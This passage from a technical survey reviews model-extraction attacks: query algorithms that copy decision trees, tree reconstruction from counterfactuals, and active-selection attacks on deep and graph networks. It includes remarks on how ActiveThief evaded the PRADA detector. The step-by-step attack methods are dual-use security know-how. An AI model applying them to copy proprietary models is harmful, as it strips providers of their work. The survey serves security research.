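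For the lender's tree, the first feature gives two groups of weight ½, and the second gives four of weight ¼. From the third feature on, each surviving group splits into one of weight ¼ and one that is empty. The search examines 151 groups, counting the full set at the start, and ends with the four parities in the formula.

*Lecture 18* (Rubinfeld and Peng, 2026), notes from a course on randomness and computation, shows how to estimate a group's weight from labels. Suppose the search has dealt with the first k features. The attacker draws one set of random values for the other n − k features and combines it with two independent random draws of the first k, which gives two inputs to query. The attacker then multiplies together the two labels and the value that the group's chosen features give on each draw of the first k. The average of this product over many pairs estimates the group's weight.

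For the group without x₁, the product is just the two labels multiplied together, for two applicants who can differ only in x₁. Half the time they have the same x₁, so their labels match and the product is 1. Otherwise one label is x₂ and the other is x₃, and the product averages zero. The overall average is ½, as it should be. Random examples would almost never supply such pairs, since two random applicants seldom match on the other 19 features, but query synthesis lets the attacker construct them.

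The number of queries is polynomial but can still be large. With θ = ½, estimates accurate to θ²/4 and a failure probability of 1/n² per test, a standard bound on sampling error gives about 3,400 pairs per test. All the tests at one level can share the same pairs, which brings the total to about 130,000 queries for 20 features, or about an eighth of all possible inputs. The advantage over querying every input becomes clear as the number of features grows. With 40 features, the same calculation gives about 320,000 queries, against about a trillion possible inputs.

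The attacker ends up with something like the sign of 0.49x₂ + 0.52x₁x₂ + 0.50x₃ − 0.48x₁x₃. This is a usable copy, but it isn't a tree, and nobody could read the lender's rules from a copy with hundreds of terms. For a tree of depth d, every coefficient is a multiple of 2^(−d), so an attacker can round good enough estimates to the true values. Rubinfeld and Peng note that this recovers the exact function with a number of queries polynomial in n and 2^d.

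If the copy is not exact, its error rate depends on the assumption that inputs are uniformly random. A leaf ten tests deep receives only one in 1,024 such inputs. A copy with ε = 0.001 could therefore be wrong on that entire leaf, even if most of the lender's real applicants reach it.

### What the queries save

Chandrasekaran and colleagues use the reduction from extraction to query synthesis to turn this algorithm into an attack whose query complexity is polynomial in n, 1/ε and the size of the tree. This guarantee is much weaker than the one for halfspaces, where the number of labels grew with the logarithm of 1/ε. It does not show that an attacker needs fewer labels than a passive learner.

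In *Implementation Issues in the Fourier Transform Algorithm*, Mansour and Sahar ran the algorithm on trees with 41 features. Their copies of a depth-three tree and a depth-five tree made no errors on random test inputs. For the deeper tree, they estimated a group's weight from 100 draws of the later features, each completed in 5,600 ways, so a single test could take 560,000 queries. That would cost $56 at $0.0001 per query, and the search requires many tests. They also found a way to catch bad estimates with little extra work. The weights of a group's two halves should add up to the group's weight, so the program repeated the estimates whenever they did not. On another target, a majority vote of 41 features, this check reduced the error from 13.7% to zero.

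Random examples contain enough information to do better. Any tree of depth five can be written with 31 tests and 32 leaf labels, so with 41 features there are at most 41^31 · 2^32 such trees, or about 10^60. For any distribution of inputs, a passive learner who picks any tree that fits all the examples needs at most (ln(number of trees) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples to get an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 1% and δ = 0.05, that is about 14,000 examples, far fewer than Mansour and Sahar's program could use in one test.

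The difficulty is finding a tree that fits the examples. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) describes a standard method that uses on the order of s·log n random examples for a tree of size s and finds a matching tree by dynamic programming, but its running time is exponential in n. Kushilevitz and Mansour's queries replace this search with a much shorter one, which saves computation but does not reduce the revenue of a provider who charges per query.

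### Producing an actual tree

An attacker may want a tree because trees are easy to read and quick to run. Koch and colleagues proved that queries do not make finding one efficient in general. Their attacker can query a target that some tree of size s computes, and also sees random labelled examples from a distribution D. If the attacker could always find a tree of size s with a small constant error under D in polynomial time, every problem in NP would have an efficient randomised algorithm, which few researchers believe.

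Earlier hardness proofs, which covered only random examples, encoded the solution to a hard problem in the target. In one construction, the target is an OR of certain features, and finding those features solves the problem. This construction fails when the learner can make queries, because it can turn on one feature at a time and see which ones make the label positive. Koch and colleagues therefore needed a target whose labels are easy to compute but whose smallest decision tree is hard to find.

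The proof starts from a graph, with one feature for each vertex. In the basic version, the target function labels an input 1 when exactly two features are on and an edge joins their vertices. Anyone with a list of edges can compute that label, but the size of the smallest tree depends on the size of the graph's smallest vertex cover, which is the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge. Even approximating that size is NP-hard. The full proof enlarges the target until this dependence outweighs everything else that affects the tree's size. It then identifies inputs on which, if the graph has no small cover, every small tree must make errors.

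The result holds even if the attacker receives the entire target at the start, written out as a tree. The result therefore concerns computing time, not the number of queries. *Superconstant Inapproximability of Decision Tree Learning* (2024) extends the hardness to attackers who accept a tree several times larger than necessary. Such results are rare for learners with queries. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) mentions them for only one class besides trees, formulas that are ORs of ANDs.

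Uniform inputs make the task much easier. Koch and colleagues contrast their theorem with an algorithm by Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan, which uses queries to produce a tree under the uniform distribution. Its running time is almost polynomial, at a polynomial in n multiplied by s^(O(log log s)). An attacker with a sample of real inputs can check whether they look uniform enough. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) combines such a test with a query learner that outputs a tree, and the error guarantee applies whenever the inputs pass. The combined algorithm is slower, with a running time of (n/ε)^(O(log(s/ε))).

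### Buying only the doubtful labels

For their experiments on trees, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used importance-weighted active learning (IWAL), a method by Beygelzimer and colleagues. The attacker goes through unlabelled inputs one at a time and decides whether each label is worth buying:

1. Fit a tree to the labels bought so far, and note the label it gives the new input x.
2. Find the best alternative tree that gives x a different label, and compute how much higher its error is on the labels bought so far.
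3. If the gap is small, the label of x is in real doubt, so buy it. If the gap is large, buy it only with some probability p, which falls as the gap grows.
4. Give each label bought with probability p a weight of 1/p in later error calculations.

The weights correct for the labels the attacker skipped. If the attacker queries a certain kind of input with probability 0.1, each label it receives is counted ten times, so the estimated error is right on average.

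How much this saves depends on what counts as a small gap. The cutoff after n inputs is √(c·ln n/(n − 1)) + c·ln n/(n − 1), and the inventors of IWAL set c = 8 for trees. After 100 inputs the cutoff is 0.98, so the attacker buys practically every label. After 250,000 it is still 0.02, or two percentage points of error. If the attacker forms the alternative tree by relabelling the leaf that x reaches, and that leaf holds 1% of the inputs, the error can rise by at most one percentage point. This is below the cutoff, so the attacker buys the label of every input in that leaf. IWAL therefore has few chances to save labels on a tree with many small leaves.

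The theoretical guarantee for IWAL also assumes conditions on the inputs and an exact search for the best tree. Chandrasekaran and colleagues drew inputs uniformly at random and built trees with an ordinary tree-learning program, so their results are only experimental evidence.

### Following the leaf identifiers

They compared IWAL with path-finding, an attack by Tramèr and colleagues on services that return an identifier for the leaf an input reaches. The attacker starts from any input and changes one feature at a time, watching for the identifier to change. This gives the range of values each feature can take while the input stays in the same leaf. Each new identifier marks another leaf, and the attacker repeats the process from there.

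The three-leaf lender's tree described earlier tests income and then past defaults. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and no default reaches the approval leaf. If the attacker lowers the income, the identifier changes at 30,000, and binary search can locate this threshold to the nearest unit in at most 16 answers. Adding a default to the original applicant leads to another refusal leaf with its own identifier. Adding one to a low-income applicant does not change the identifier, so the attacker learns that the tree ignores defaults there. Labels alone would not show directly which of the two rules caused a refusal.

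*Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (Black, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such identifiers can help an attacker who must label a fixed pool of n points with d features. Identifiers effectively give every leaf its own label, and a tree with a constant number of leaves then takes on the order of d + log n queries, whatever the pool. When the leaves share only two labels, some trees require a number of queries proportional to n.

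A single feature is enough to see why. Suppose a tree labels one point out of a million as 1 and all the others as 0. With labels only, the attacker may have to try nearly every point. If the tree has separate leaves for the points below, at and above the exception, the identifiers show on which side of it each query fell, and binary search finds it in about 20 answers. (The constant in the general bound grows exponentially with the number of leaves, so it is informative mainly for small trees.)

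Chandrasekaran and colleagues report results for two attacks, IWAL and path-finding. IWAL used only labels, while path-finding also used leaf identifiers and could send inputs with missing features.

| Data set | Accuracy of target | Queries, path-finding | Queries, IWAL | Accuracy of IWAL's copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 81.2% | 18,323 | 244,188 | 80.2% |
| GSS happiness | 79% | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.3% |
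| Iris | 86.8% | 246 | 361 | 89.4% |
| Steak | 52.1% | 5,205 | 1,334 | 73.1% |

On the two larger targets, IWAL needed about 13 times as many queries as path-finding. The paper calls the increase nominal, and at $0.0001 per query the attack on the Adult tree would still have cost $24. But the experiment does not show that choosing which inputs to label reduced the number of queries needed, because the table has no passive baseline. The attacker bought more than five times as many labels as the Adult data set has complete records (about 45,000). An ordinary tree trained on that many random labelled inputs might have done as well.

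The table also reports accuracy instead of fidelity. On the Steak data, the copy was right on 73.1% of test points and the target on 52.1%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 21% of them. The copy learned only from the target's labels, and its extra accuracy came from points where it disagreed with the target and happened to be right. For Adult, which has two classes, the accuracies are consistent with any fidelity from 61.4% to 99%.

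### A bound on the number of labels

Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, gave the first explicit answer to the question of how many labels a good active learner would need to copy a tree. Their answer uses a quantity called the disagreement coefficient.

If a learner has narrowed the candidates to trees that differ from some tree h on at most a share r of the pool, it still has to consider every point on which any of these trees disagrees with h. The disagreement coefficient θ is the largest ratio of the share of these disputed points to r, over all h and r. For a threshold on a line and a pool of n points, the candidates can move the threshold by rn points in either direction, so they dispute about 2rn points and θ is about 2. Each time the learner halves the remaining error, the region worth querying also shrinks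 by about half. If θ is very large, trees that each differ very little from h can together dispute most of the pool, in which case narrowing down the candidates hardly reduces the number of points to check.

For trees of depth at most d on a pool of n points, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues proved that the disagreement coefficient θ is O(ln^d n). Earlier work had shown only that the coefficient is finite for trees on continuous, uniformly distributed inputs. The proof assumes that no path from the root to a leaf tests the same feature twice and that the points fill a regular grid.

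If a path may test a feature twice, a tree can isolate a thin slice of the grid by testing whether x₁ is at least 40 and then whether it is at most 40. On a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 points, each slice holds 1% of the points, but there is such a tree for every slice, so the disagreements among these trees cover the whole grid. In general, θ is then at least on the order of n^(1/D), where D is the number of features.

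Without the grid, a tree can isolate a single point even if it never repeats a feature. Suppose all n points lie on a diagonal, so that the fortieth point is (40, 40, …, 40). A tree that tests x₁ ≥ 40 and then x₂ ≤ 40 picks out that point alone. Each such tree differs from an all-zero tree on only one point, but together they differ from it on all n, so θ is at least n. The grid assumption can be relaxed a little. If some grid points have up to λ times the weight of others, θ rises by a factor of at most λ².

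The first assumption matters less at ordinary sizes than the formulas suggest. For n = 1,000,000 and three features, n^(1/3) is 100, while ln³ n is about 2,600. The logarithmic expression is smaller only once n exceeds about 26 trillion. Both expressions leave out constants, and n^(1/D) is only a lower bound, so this comparison doesn't show that repeated tests are harmless.

The same problem affects the number of labels. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues combined their bound on θ with a new learner, which samples labels from the disputed region, discards trees that are provably worse than another candidate, and repeats. Its copy has at most 1 + ε times the error of the best tree in the class. When the target belongs to the class and all the answers are true, the best error is zero, so the copy must match the target on the whole pool. The leading term of the query complexity is

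ln^(2d+2)(n) · (2^d·(d + ln D)·d + ln(1/δ)),

up to a constant, and a further term grows with 1/ε².

For n = 1,000,000 and d = 3, the factor ln⁸ n alone is about 1.3 billion. An attacker could label the entire pool with a million queries, so the bound does not guarantee any reduction in queries. Even for d = 2, ln⁶ n is about seven million. With d = 3, the factor drops below n only when the pool has more than about 200 billion points.

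This is an upper bound, and the learner may need far fewer labels in practice. On a 100 × 100 × 100 grid there are at most about 2^58 depth-three trees that never repeat a feature on a path, so if each answer could halve the candidates, about 58 labels would identify the target. The true number lies between 58 and a million, but the proof does not show where.

### Rebuilding a tree from counterfactuals

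Richer answers change the problem completely. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, designed the Tree Reconstruction Attack for services that return optimal (exactly nearest) counterfactuals. The attacker must also be able to name a box-shaped region and have the service search only inside it. The attack keeps a list of unexplored regions, which begins with the whole input space, and repeats these steps:

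1. Take a region from the list and query its centre, which returns a label and the nearest counterfactual within the region.
2. If there is no counterfactual, the whole region has the same label. Record it as a leaf.
3. Otherwise, see which features differ between the centre and the counterfactual. Cut the region at those values and put the pieces on the list.

Suppose both features run from 0 to 1, and the target labels a point positive when x₁ ≤ 0.7 and x₂ > 0.4. The centre (0.5, 0.5) is positive, and its nearest counterfactual is (0.5, 0.4), so the attacker cuts the square at x₂ = 0.4. The centre of the lower piece has no counterfactual within that piece, so the piece is a leaf. The centre of the upper piece is (0.5, 0.7), and its nearest counterfactual is (0.7, 0.7), so the attacker cuts that piece at x₁ = 0.7. Two more queries confirm that both resulting pieces are leaves, so the attacker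 recovers the target exactly with five queries in total.

A counterfactual reveals more than any label could, because it gives the exact position of a boundary. It is also the nearest point with a different label, so every point closer to the query must have the same label as the query. An answer that no counterfactual exists gives the labels of infinitely many points at once. An attacker who sees only labels could query a thousand points in a region and still not know whether a small area between them has a different label.

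The attack can waste queries by finding cuts in the wrong order. Suppose the target puts everything with x₂ > 0.8 in one class and divides the rest into two others at x₁ = 0.6. The boundary nearest to (0.5, 0.5) is x₁ = 0.6, so the attacker cuts the whole square there, although the target uses that threshold only where x₂ ≤ 0.8. The attacker must then find the boundary at x₂ = 0.8 twice, once in each half, and needs seven queries instead of the five needed if the first cut were at x₂ = 0.8.

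Khouna and colleagues measure this waste with a competitive ratio, which is the number of queries an attack needs divided by the number needed by someone who already knows the target and only has to confirm it. The measure comes from the study of problems such as robots exploring unknown buildings. In the example it is 7/5. In general, if the target has sᵢ thresholds on feature i and n thresholds in total, the thresholds divide the space into a grid of G = (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)… cells. In the worst case the attack queries every cell once and makes one further query for each cut, for a total of 2G − 1 queries, while someone who knows the target may need only 2n + 1. With three thresholds on each of ten features, the attack can take about 2.1 million queries, compared with 61. Khouna and colleagues proved that no attack that works by cutting up regions in this way can have a better ratio, whichever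 points it queries.

They also give a simpler expression for the worst case, proportional to the product of the split counts sᵢ, which is at most (n/p)^p for a tree that uses p features. This omits a factor of up to 2^p, which matters for yes-or-no features. With 20 such features, the product is 1, but the grid has 1,048,576 cells.

Trees trained on public data were much easier to extract. Khouna and colleagues trained trees on data sets including Adult and COMPAS (which concerns reoffending), with maximum depths from 4 to 10 or no limit. They computed optimal counterfactuals with a mixed-integer programming solver. They used three baselines: path-finding, CF and DualCF. CF and DualCF train a copy on labelled inputs and their counterfactuals, and DualCF also queries for the counterfactuals of those counterfactuals.

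The Tree Reconstruction Attack had higher fidelity than CF and DualCF at every query budget. It usually took orders of magnitude fewer queries than path-finding to recover a tree exactly, though this advantage shrank for large trees on the data sets with the most features.

Leaf identifiers do not help against a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. The Tree Reconstruction Attack still works because a forest's boundaries, like a single tree's, are cuts along single features. On COMPAS, the attack recovered every forest exactly.

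| Trees in forest | Nodes in forest | Queries for exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

With 3,000 queries each, CF and DualCF reached 98% to 100% fidelity on test data but could not certify that a copy was exact. The number of queries for exact recovery grew roughly as the number of nodes to the power 0.38, because the trees in a forest are largely redundant. If each counterfactual changes a single feature, 148 queries correspond to about 74 regions, so the forest with 9,151 nodes was equivalent to a fairly small tree. COMPAS is also a favourable case because it has only five features, three of them binary, which leaves few possible splits.

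CF and DualCF usually did better with counterfactuals from DiCE, a heuristic program that does not guarantee the nearest point. Khouna and colleagues suggest that DiCE's points were more varied, which helps when the attacker is only training a copy. But the Tree Reconstruction Attack depends on optimal counterfactuals. If a heuristic search fails to find a counterfactual that exists, the attacker records the region as a leaf and the copy is wrong there.

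## The case that active selection also makes deep networks cheap to copy

The argument that choosing queries well lets an attacker copy a deep network with few of them rests on experiments, since nobody has proved a bound for deep networks like the one for halfspaces. As with adaptive retraining, the reasoning is that an attacker gains little from answers the copy can already predict. An attacker who queries only inputs on which the copy is uncertain, or which are unlike anything already labelled, should therefore need fewer queries. In the best of these experiments, a copy trained on at most 30,000 labels agreed with its target on 98% of test inputs. Measuring how much the selection contributed requires a comparison with the same number of queries chosen at random.

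### From altered inputs to a public pool

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues published the first well-known attack of this kind on deep networks in 2017. Their method is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, and the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls it the seminal work on choosing queries. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of the copy's outputs with respect to its inputs, so it shows which small changes to an input would alter the copy's output fastest. The attacker gets labels for a few inputs, trains a copy on them, shifts each input in the direction the Jacobian indicates, and queries the shifted versions. Each round doubles the training set and adds points where the copy's output is changing.

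The method needs starting inputs that resemble the target's own data, such as digits that the attacker has drawn by hand. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, removed this requirement by drawing queries from a large public collection of images or text that need not have anything to do with the target's task. Their attack, later named ActiveThief, is pool-based active learning with the target as the labeller:

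1. Draw a small random seed set from the pool and buy its labels.
2. Train a copy on all the labels bought so far.
3. Run the copy on the rest of the pool, which costs no queries, and score each item with a selection rule.
4. Query the items with the highest scores, then return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

With a budget of 30,000 queries, Pal and colleagues used 6,000 for a random validation set and 3,000 for the seed set. The selection rule chose the other 21,000, or 70% of the total, in ten rounds of 2,100.

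### How the rules score an item

For each item, the copy outputs a probability for each class. Uncertainty rules select items where no class is clearly the most probable. Entropy, −Σ pᵢ·ln pᵢ, is highest when the probabilities are equal. The margin is the gap between the two largest probabilities, so a smaller margin means more uncertainty. An item with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has an entropy of 1.03 and a margin of 0.2, while one with (0.5, 0.5, 0) has an entropy of 0.69 and a margin of 0. An attacker using entropy would therefore query the first item, and one using the margin would query the second. A third measure, least confidence, uses only the largest probability and would rank the two equally.

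Uncertainty rules can fill a batch with near-duplicates, since similar items get similar scores. For better coverage, the k-centre rule picks the item whose probability list is farthest from that of its nearest labelled item, treats it as labelled, and repeats. Suppose the copy gives two labelled items the lists (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A new item at (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a squared distance of 0.5 from both, and one at (0, 0.1, 0.9) has a squared distance of 1.62 from the nearer one. The rule picks the second item because it is farther from the labelled items, even though the copy already gives one class a probability of 0.9.

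Another rule estimates how far each item lies from the copy's decision boundary. For a halfspace through the origin with unit normal vector w, the distance from an item x is |⟨w, x⟩|. A network's boundary is curved, so the attacker uses DeepFool, a method for making adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them). DeepFool treats the network as linear near x, steps to where that linear version would change its label, and repeats until the network's own label changes. The length of the total step approximates the distance. DeepFool active learning (DFAL) queries the original versions of the items with the smallest total steps.

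Pal and colleagues also combined the last two rules. DFAL first shortlists items close to the boundary, as many as the total budget allows, and k-centre then picks a varied batch from them. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), an independent comparison of attacks, used a slightly modified version of this combination.

An attacker can also train several copies with different architectures and query the items on which they disagree. If four of five copies vote "ship" and one votes "truck", the entropy of the votes is 0.50. If all five vote differently, it is 1.61. A similar rule uses the entropy of the copies' average probabilities, which also accounts for their confidence.

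### ActiveThief's results

The image targets were networks with 12 convolutional layers, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The text targets were smaller convolutional networks that classified film reviews (MR and IMDB), news articles (AG News) and questions (QC). The image pool was 100,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection, and the text pool was about 89,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Each target returned only labels, and its copy had the same architecture.

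Pal and colleagues report that their attack, with 30,000 queries, improved fidelity by a factor of 4.70 on images and 2.11 on text over 100,000 queries of uniform random noise. Noise makes poor queries for a deep network because the targets gave most noise images the same few labels ("frog" was the most common on CIFAR-10), so the copy was trained on hardly any examples of the other classes. By the same averaging, 30,000 queries drawn at random from the public pool would have improved fidelity over noise by factors of 4.47 and 1.94. Nearly all of the reported gain therefore comes from using real images and sentences.

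A direct comparison with random choice shows the effect of selection more clearly. The table uses the k-centre rule because Pal and colleagues ran it on both images and text.

| Target's data | Random, 10,000 queries | k-centre, 10,000 | Random, 30,000 | k-centre, 30,000 | Mean gain over five budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.6% | 95.8% | 97.4% | 98.0% | 1.2 points |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62.4% | 71.4% | 71.6% | 82.9% | 9.9 |
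| CIFAR-10 | 63.8% | 64.2% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 1.0 |
| GTSRB | 67.7% | 70.9% | 83.8% | 85.9% | 3.3 |
| MR | 76.5% | 77.1% | 82.4% | 84.0% | 2.1 |
| IMDB | 71.7% | 77.7% | 79.2% | 82.9% | 3.3 |
| AG News | 74.5% | 75.9% | 84.2% | 86.0% | 1.0 |
| QC | 53.0% | 56.8% | 60.4% | 71.8% | 7.4 |

These results are good evidence that selection helps. Across eight targets and five budgets, k-centre beat random choice in 38 of 40 comparisons, by 3.6 points on average. On images, the combination of DFAL and k-centre had the highest fidelity of any rule in 13 of 20 experiments. Plain entropy was less reliable and did worse than random choice six times on images.

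Individual entries are less reliable than the overall pattern because each seems to come from a single run. On IMDB, fidelity with random queries fell from 78.8% to 74.7% when the query budget rose from 15,000 to 20,000. More data should not make a copy worse, so chance can evidently produce differences of about four points. The conference version, *ACTIVETHIEF* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), leaves out Fashion-MNIST and QC, the two targets on which selection gained most. On the remaining six targets, the average gain from k-centre is 2.0 points.

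*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations, recommends comparing the number of queries that each method needs to reach the same fidelity. This comparison shows how many queries an attacker saves, which a difference in fidelity does not. Interpolating between the budgets in Pal and colleagues' results gives a rough version of it. To match a copy made with 20,000 queries chosen by k-centre, an attacker choosing at random would have needed about 22,000 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 25,000 on IMDB, and 28,000 to 30,000 on MR, GTSRB and AG News. On Fashion-MNIST and QC, random choice still had lower fidelity at 30,000 queries. The usual saving was therefore between a tenth and a third, far less than active learning saves on halfspaces, though it was larger on those two datasets.

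Active selection saves very little money. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used a price of $0.0001 per query, at which 30,000 queries cost $3 however the attacker chooses them. Selection matters more when the service limits the number of queries or charges far more for each.

Fidelity improved more when the targets returned probabilities for every class instead of only labels than it did from active selection. With 10,000 queries, probabilities gave 77.3% fidelity on CIFAR-10 and 86.9% on GTSRB, compared with 64.2% and 72.7% for the best label-only results. The CIFAR-10 figure is slightly better than the result from 30,000 random queries with labels only.

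Pal and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples made on a copy would fool the target. On MNIST, examples from a DFAL copy fooled the target 59.6% of the time, against 49.8% for a copy from random queries and 40.3% for one from Papernot's method. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, random queries did about as well as selected ones, and both beat Papernot's method. Querying with real images also made the copying harder to detect. A detector called PRADA, which checks whether the distances between a customer's queries follow a bell curve, detected Papernot's attack within 710 queries on all three image targets but did not detect ActiveThief even at 30,000.

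### Marich

Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, tried to derive the selection rule from a precise goal. They call a copy distributionally equivalent to its target if the two produce the same joint distribution of inputs and predicted labels, whatever distribution the queries come from. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Their main theorem says that, for a given query distribution, the smallest achievable divergence is at most the minimum over all copies of

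(average prediction loss against the target) − (average entropy of the copy's predictions).

This suggests choosing queries on which the copy is uncertain and on which it disagrees with the target. In each round, Marich does this in three steps:

1. Take the B pool items with the highest entropy.
2. For each, compute how the entropy would change with small changes to the input. Group the items by these gradients and keep the 80% closest to the centres of the groups, so that the batch is varied.
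3. Find the already labelled items on which the copy fits the target worst, and keep the 80% of the remaining candidates that are closest to them.

The third step relies on old queries because the attacker cannot tell which new items the copy gets wrong without querying their labels. A round with B = 250 therefore ends with 160 queries.

The theorem does not guarantee that this works, and as stated it is not true in general. The proof assumes that the copy's predictions never have more entropy than the target's, on the grounds that the copy learned from the target. Suppose a two-class target always gives the same label to the same input, and a copy gives that label a probability of 0.8. The copy's loss is 0.22 and its entropy is 0.50, so the theorem would put the smallest divergence at −0.28 or below, but a divergence cannot be negative. The assumption is likely to fail for a target that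 returns only labels.

Even a corrected version of the theorem would not bound the number of queries. The theorem relates the divergence to the loss and entropy for a given query distribution, but it does not show how many labels are needed to make the loss small, or how well the copy will perform on inputs from outside that distribution. Zhao and colleagues list this as an open problem for the field, since current theory cannot quantify the limits of extraction. Marich's query counts, like ActiveThief's, are therefore measurements on particular targets.

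Some of the measurements are impressive. Karmakar and Basu compared Marich with random choice and four standard selection rules at equal budgets, using only labels. The appendix gives each copy's accuracy on the target's own task.

| Target and copy | Source of queries | Queries | Random | Best standard rule | Marich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, same type | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 46.9% | 52.6% | 74.0% |
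| Logistic regression, same type | CIFAR-10 photographs | 959 | 69.2% | 79.1% | 81.1% |
| Convolutional network, same type | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | 82.5% | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| ResNet, copied by a smaller network | ImageNet | 8,429 | 40.7% | 42.1% | 56.1% |
| ResNet, copied by a pre-trained ResNet18 | ImageNet | 8,429 | 70.5% | 70.7% | 71.7% |

(The main text gives 6,317 queries for the third row.) The first three targets classified MNIST digits, and the ResNet, a much deeper network, classified CIFAR-10 photographs. Marich did best in every row, but its lead over random choice ranged from about one point to 27. The largest lead was on a linear model, which an attacker can copy more easily by other means. Among the deep targets, the strongest evidence for active selection is the 15-point lead on the ResNet when the copy was a smaller network.

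That gain is hard to explain. In the same experiment, the four standard rules scored between 37.2% and 42.1%, no better overall than random choice. One of them was plain entropy, which is also Marich's first step. If both methods start from the same copy and choose batches of the same size, their first batches must share at least 44% of their items, because Marich keeps 64 of every 100 high-entropy items and plain entropy takes the top 64. The other two steps would have to account for a difference of 16 points. Karmakar and Basu compare the three steps by running time, but do not report how accurate the copy would be without each one.

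The last row also suggests that active selection helps less when the attacker starts with a stronger model. With a pre-trained ResNet18, random queries alone gave 70.5%, up from 40.7% with the smaller network, which left little for selection to add.

### Army of Thieves

*Army of Thieves* (Jindal, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) combined several improvements, which makes the contribution of selection harder to isolate. The attack trained five pre-trained networks of different designs as a joint copy, queried the items on which they were uncertain or disagreed, and took their majority vote as the copy's answer. The targets were ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs), Caltech-256 (256 classes of objects) and CUBS-200 (200 species of birds). The attack could query up to 30,000 of the 1.2 million images in ImageNet, and the target returned only labels.

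After using up its queries, the attacker applies a semi-supervised step to images it has not queried. (Jagielski and colleagues had already used semi-supervised learning for extraction.) It selects images that all five networks label the same way with at least 90% confidence, and whose labels stay the same when the image is flipped. The networks then train on these images, treating the shared label as correct.

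| Copy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUBS-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, random queries | 76.9% | 42.8% | 61.2% | 36.9% |
| One network, entropy | 75.3% | 40.8% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| One network, k-centre | 75.7% | 42.8% | 61.2% | 37.7% |
| ResNet-34 member of the ensemble | 75.3% | 44.4% | 61.9% | 39.2% |
| Whole ensemble, entropy of averaged predictions | 83.0% | 49.9% | 64.9% | 41.7% |
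| The same with the semi-supervised step | 83.6% | 51.8% | 63.0% | 42.2% |
| The same with k-centre added | 82.6% | 50.4% | 69.7% | 50.2% |

Jindal and colleagues did not train an ensemble on random queries, which would have been the cleanest test of selection. The closest substitute is to compare the ResNet-34 member, trained on the ensemble's queries, with a single network trained on random ones. The difference ranges from −1.6 to +2.3 points. Even this comparison may overstate the benefit of selection, because the figures for individual members are their best results and the random-query figures appear to come from earlier work with its own training methods. Using the vote of all five members instead of that one added 2.5 to 7.6 points. The semi-supervised step changed fidelity by −1.9 to +1.9 points.

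The last row is better evidence for selection. Adding k-centre to the ensemble raised fidelity by 6.6 points on Caltech-256 and 8.0 on CUBS-200, but lowered it by about one point on the other two targets. Adding k-centre to Black-Box Dissector, an earlier attack in the comparison, also raised fidelity on CUBS-200, from 39.1% to 48.5%. Most ImageNet pictures are of little use for telling 200 bird species apart, so a rule that spreads queries across the copy's predictions plausibly helps there.

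But these gains are over uncertainty-based rules, not random choice. On the same two targets, a single network using entropy did about five points worse than one using random queries. K-centre may have helped the ensemble partly by undoing the harm caused by choosing uncertain items.

Among the five members, higher fidelity did not always make a copy more useful to an attacker planning evasion. EfficientNet, the strongest of them on ordinary photographs, reached 87.1% fidelity on CIFAR-10 by itself, higher than the whole ensemble, but adversarial examples made on it fooled the target only 54.8% of the time. The ResNet-34 member had the target's architecture but a fidelity of only 75.3%, and examples made on it fooled the target 97.6% of the time.

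### Small budgets on graphs

More recent evidence comes from graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network using each node's features and links. The nodes might be researchers, for example, linked by joint papers. *CEGA* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the service would notice or refuse large batches of queries, and allows the attacker at most 20 queries per class. The attacker knows the features and links of the candidate nodes and ranks them in three ways. PageRank, which scores a node highly if other well-connected nodes link to it, favours central nodes. Entropy favours nodes on which the copy is uncertain, and a diversity score favours groups with few queries so far. PageRank counts most at first, when the copy's predictions are poor, and the other two gain weight as the copy improves.

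| Data set | Fidelity, random | Fidelity, CEGA | Reduction in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor-CS | 91.4% | 93.4% | 23% |
| Coauthor-Physics | 93.2% | 95.8% | 39% |
| Amazon-Computer | 88.5% | 90.8% | 20% |
| Amazon-Photo | 93.3% | 95.3% | 30% |
| Cora-Full | 74.1% | 77.9% | 15% |
| DBLP | 73.9% | 78.5% | 18% |

Averaged over five runs, CEGA beat random choice by 2.0 to 4.6 points on every data set. These gains are about the size of ActiveThief's average gain, but CEGA used far fewer queries. Its results also varied less from run to run than those of random choice, which matters to an attacker who has only one attempt. CEGA's lead over AGE, an older selection method for graphs, was smaller, and AGE was slightly ahead on Coauthor-CS.

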